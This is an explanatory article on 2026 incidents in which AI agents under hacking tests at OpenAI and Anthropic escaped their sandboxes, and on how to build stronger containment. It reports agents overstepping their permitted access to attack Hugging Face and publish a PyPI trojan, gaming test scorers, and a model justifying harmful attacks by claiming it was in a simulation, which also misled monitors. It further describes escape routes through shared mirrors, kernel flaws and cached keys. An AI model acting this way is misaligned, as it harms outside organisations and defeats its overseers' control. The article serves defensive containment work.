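AI companies test their models' hacking ability before release, so the test environment has to contain an agent whose task is to break into computer systems. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had reached the Internet from environments meant to be sealed, and had broken into other organisations' systems. Neither company reported that the agents had copied themselves onto those systems, so these were not worms. But a worm that plans its own attacks would face the same kinds of barrier, and the two companies' barriers failed for different reasons.

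### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, each agent ran in its own container without direct Internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, played a smaller part.

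The agents could install software only from a shared package mirror, an internal server that holds copies of public packages. The server did not hide users' activity from one another, and some agents noticed traces of the others and began leaving notes for them there. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched for these tests never took part.

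Agents usually looked for help because they could not solve their tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

On 8 July, agents reached the Internet by exploiting a flaw in the mirror that its maker did not know about. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also changed a private source repository, but the change never reached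 a release.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. METR's investigators think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The investigators had about 1,300 full transcripts and used AI tools, which they say are often unreliable, to read most of the material. Their counts of agents and messages come from a copy of the board, so they are more reliable than their account of motives. Under both explanations, no person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

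Malicious text usually has to travel from one agent to the next, as the self-replicating prompts did. Here each agent that found the board could read everything on it, and OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes of their behaviour. The mirror acted as a hub, like a fleet server connected to every robot. Isolating the agents in separate containers did little to limit the spread of ideas and stolen credentials, because every container was connected to the hub.

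### Two months of warnings

Agents had misused the mirror since the spring. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note there asking for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the Internet through the mirror, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden access. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the mirror. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised against stopping it, saying there was no need.

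On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the mirror and took it offline. OpenAI then found an unauthorised administrator account, rebuilt the server, removed the password all the agents shared and blocked the flaws they had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the Internet again the next day through a different flaw.

The repair fixed particular flaws but kept what made them useful, a server that agents could reach and that could itself reach the outside. Patching has the same weakness against a worm that can choose its attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and says the leaders of incident response did not grasp the message board's significance at the time.

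Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after agents attacked its own research systems and set off an alert. Agents had regained access to the Internet 12 days earlier, on 8 July.

### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests, all of which were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden text from another machine. The models were told in their prompts that they had no Internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies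 had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the system was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

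The Mythos 5 package was a trojan that did not copy itself, and it resembled the counterfeit torchtriton package of 2022. Instructions inside the exercise told a fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, and the model created one with that name. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them. The malware stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's automatic checks then removed the package. A scanner that runs suspicious software needs its own sandbox, without credentials that malware can use elsewhere.

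Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew much of that explanation in a later assessment. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence that the Internet was real, and the model usually attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to finish its task.

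The later assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Before the January case was disclosed, Rep. Casar's office, in the US House of Representatives, had complained in a letter that the earliest case then known, from April, went unnoticed for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it.

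### Barriers that broke and barriers that were missing

Anthropic stressed that OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, while its own used a path that was already open. The distinction favors Anthropic, but it matters for deciding what to fix.

| Incident | Intended isolation | What went wrong | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | No direct Internet access, packages from a mirror | Agents exploited flaws in the mirror | No service that agents can reach and that can reach the outside |
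| Anthropic, four incidents in 2026 | No Internet access | The connection was open by mistake | Testing the connection before each run |
| UK AISI, reported 4 August 2026 | None, because the testers allowed Internet access | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online | Clear limits on targets and live monitoring |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports the third case, which happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The test plan included Internet access, so no sandbox could have prevented the incident without changing the test. The remaining safeguards were the model's restraint and the people watching it.

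Misconfigurations seem to be the more common problem. When Anthropic checked recent tests it had run inside its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through the barrier to reach off-limits outside systems. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to harm outside the sandbox. A missing barrier is also easier to fix, because a tester can check for one by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox. The same check would have passed in OpenAI's tests, where the direct route was closed.

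Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is probably true, because the models used basic techniques and had no barrier to get past while the connections were open. But the incidents don't show whether the same sandboxes, with their connections closed, would hold a model that tried to escape.

### Attacks through shared code

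Agents can also attack each other even when the isolation between their machines works. On 13 August Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published experiments with several copies of Claude working in one environment. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes one experiment in which three identical agents, each on its own virtual machine, had contradictory tasks and worked on a program on a fourth machine. They planted self-copying scripts against each other through this shared codebase.

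The agents didn't have to break out of their virtual machines, because their tasks involved changing the shared program, so a stricter sandbox around each agent would have made little difference. It would help more to give each agent its own copy of the code and have a person or an independent program check each change before merging it. The npm worms exploited the same kind of trust by publishing infected releases from genuine accounts.

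AISI tested whether models attempt supply-chain attacks without being asked. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed one against targets outside its assigned exercise in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. If runs are independent, ten runs would produce at least one such attack with a probability of

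1 − 0.708¹⁰ ≈ 97%

for Astra and about 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The whole test was a simulation, and OpenAI's hacking filters were off, so the figures do not show how often customers would see this. They do suggest that designers of test environments should expect such attempts. An agent that can publish a package has a route out of the sandbox even if nobody has given it a reason to use one.

### The Toronto team's four layers

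Guan and colleagues, whose worm spread through a test network at the University of Toronto, had to contain a program built to break into every machine it found. They ran it only inside virtual machines, never directly on the laboratory's servers. They added four layers of protection, all of which run on the host or in services that support it:

- A filter on network traffic refuses everything that leaves the virtual machines unless a rule allows it.
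- A proxy, a server that answers requests on behalf of others, makes the Internet appear to be available for downloading packages, but it supplies only files that the researchers stored in advance.
- A block on the laboratory servers themselves closes other routes out, including any that the proxy or DNS lookups might open.
- A cryptographic check prevents anyone from running the worm outside the sandbox by accident.

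A separate program checks continuously that these rules are intact, and another restores any that have been disrupted.

The design follows one rule, that "containment enforcement must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach". This is because the worm rewrote its own code several times after an attack or an attempt to copy itself had failed, and because a malicious program with full control of a virtual machine can change or switch off any security software inside it. Instructions in a prompt are weaker still, as the tests of written rules against *AgentWorm* showed, because the model itself has to enforce them.

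OpenAI's network rules were also outside the agents' containers. On 9 July they blocked an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine holding its sandbox and tried to reach the Internet. The agent then went through the mirror, which it could reach and which was less restricted than the agent. Network rules therefore have to cover every service an agent can send requests to, because an agent that takes over a service gains the service's access.

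The Toronto worm used a small model and had no means of hiding, so it tested containment less severely than OpenAI's agents did. The cryptographic check protects only against mistakes, because anyone who stole the source code could remove it.

### How to build a sandbox

Containers share the host's kernel. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and take control of its host. OpenAI now requires its research sandboxes to run in micro virtual machines, which start quickly and give each sandbox its own kernel.

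Egress control limits outgoing traffic, either by blocking known bad addresses or by blocking everything except a short approved list. Only the second kind, known as default-deny, works against an agent that can find new addresses by itself. It has to cover DNS as well as web traffic, since the fake torchtriton package sent stolen files out through DNS lookups, and it has to cover indirect routes through internal services and cloud accounts. OpenAI has said it will enforce the limits both at the sandbox and at the network around it, so that an agent that gets past one set of rules still faces the other.

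Most coding tasks need packages, so many sandboxes allow access to a package mirror. A mirror that fetches new files on request connects the sandbox to the outside, even if the sandbox has no direct connection. The Toronto proxy avoids this by serving only stored files. The mirror should also be read-only for agents. At OpenAI, an agent replaced the stored copy of a trusted container image with one it controlled, so later requests for that image could have received the replacement. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. If one had, malicious code would have spread from one sandbox to another through a shared, trusted source. Requesting the image by its digest instead of its name should have exposed the swap, as it would have for Trivy's altered version tags.

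**Credentials kept outside.** Anthropic now asks its testing partners to allow one outside connection, to the service that runs the model, and to keep the key for that service outside the sandbox. A program on the host can add the key to each request, so the agent can use the service but never sees the key and can't leak it. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same password for the mirror. If each sandbox has its own short-lived credential instead, an operator can cancel one without stopping the rest and can tell which sandbox misused its credential.

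Removing shared files and any other space where one agent can read what another writes is more reliable than forbidding messages. METR's investigators found that agents needed only the permissions for installing packages to leave messages in the mirror. After OpenAI rebuilt the server, agents found another way to leave them there. A program outside the sandbox can collect the results.

Deleting a sandbox after a task removes malware that depends on files inside it, which is why OpenClaw's temporary containers stopped *AgentWorm*. The deletion has to include shared services. On 19 July, agents based on a different unreleased OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the mirror's cache and used it to regain administrator access, without needing any malware to keep running. Rebuilding the environment should therefore also include replacing every key that an agent might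 have copied and starting from files that no agent could have changed.

### Measuring how strong a sandbox is

The chance that a single agent escapes may be tiny, but laboratories run their tests thousands of times. The expected number of escapes is

runs × chance that an agent tries × chance that an attempt succeeds.

Anthropic rebuilt parts of its incidents as simulations to measure how often models attempt harmful actions. When the only solution to a task lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. If a laboratory ran such a task 10,000 times in a sandbox that stops all but one in 1,000 attempts, it should expect about 8 escapes with Mythos 5 and 3 with a newer model. A second barrier that independently stops 99% of what gets past the first would cut these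 to 0.08 and 0.03, a much larger reduction than switching to a newer model gives in this example.

Isolation barriers need to be independent of each other, because one flaw can defeat two barriers that rely on the same server. OpenAI reached the same conclusion and called for overlapping controls that do not depend on each other.

Anthropic also says it is unclear how well its simulations predict real behaviour. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on the real Internet, or they might use the same justification there, as Mythos 5 did.

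The chance that an attempt succeeds is harder to measure. Anthropic recommends that, before a test begins, testers have the model try to escape without Internet access and under close human supervision, and instruct it to stop and report if it gets out. If 300 independent attempts fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 failures in a row only about 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts, and at that rate 10,000 serious attempts would still produce about 10 escapes. The result also applies only to the model tested. OpenAI's mirror might have seemed sound until agents could find new flaws in it.

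Monitoring can limit the damage when a barrier fails. OpenAI says its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after the event, knowing what to look for. Staff had also received an alert in June and let the test continue, so an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

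Anthropic found that the monitors it uses to review transcripts after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims to be in a simulation misled the monitor too. Its newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught all the incidents they were tested on. Network traffic monitors are harder to fool this way, since a connection to an outside address is suspicious whatever reason the model gives.

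### What isolation costs

Strict isolation can make a task impossible. On 8 May an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online documents that its sandbox blocked. It kept looking for a way to get them and tried to attack the mirror. Blocking the connection was a sound precaution, but nobody had removed the tasks that needed it. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable before running it, because agents with unsolvable tasks tend to look for answers elsewhere.

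Isolation also makes tests less realistic. Real attackers have the Internet, so a sealed test may underestimate what a model can do with it. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against the danger. It allows for Internet access in some tests that need it, if its staff and the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

The wording of the prompt is easy to change, though it offers less protection. In Anthropic's incidents, the model had been told in its prompt that it had no Internet access, so when a connection worked, it could take this as evidence that the Internet was simulated. Anthropic now tells partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "do not use the Internet", which still apply if the sandbox has a flaw.

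Separating agents from each other also gives up the benefits of teamwork. To see whether cooperation helps, Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects and check each other's findings. People could watch the forum because Anthropic had set it up deliberately. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks their habit of improvising other channels arose partly from that training. A company that wants agents to cooperate can restrict them to a channel it records, but must treat messages there as untrusted text, because one misled agent can mislead the rest.

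Someone has to keep a package mirror up to date, and an agent that needs a missing package has to wait for a person to add it. Clean rebuilds take time and computing power. These demands are modest for a few dangerous tests but add up in everyday work, which helps explain why the safest settings are often reserved for high-risk tasks.

### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI removed the mirror from its research sandboxes, required virtual machines and at first denied all outgoing connections. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack. Under its August plan, high-risk agents can have access to, at most, a store of saved web content for specific tasks. The plan also calls for decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and for OpenAI to regularly attack its own defences with its own models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes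 that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

Anthropic said it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It moved its riskier tests to stronger isolation and built a classifier that blocks attempts to probe or leave a sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners who test models without the usual safeguards have to commit to using sandboxes with no Internet access by default and to verifying the settings before every test. Anthropic's own computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, a change it says began before the July incidents.

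Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks and that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic resumed most of its training but kept some high-risk environments closed until staff could review them by hand. Anthropic also had problems to fix besides containment. When its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating, the model tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, though the company's production models did not do so to the same degree.

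Most of this information comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report give far more detail than is usual after a break-in, but some of the measures they describe were still plans. METR's August investigation did not cover OpenAI's repairs. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR.
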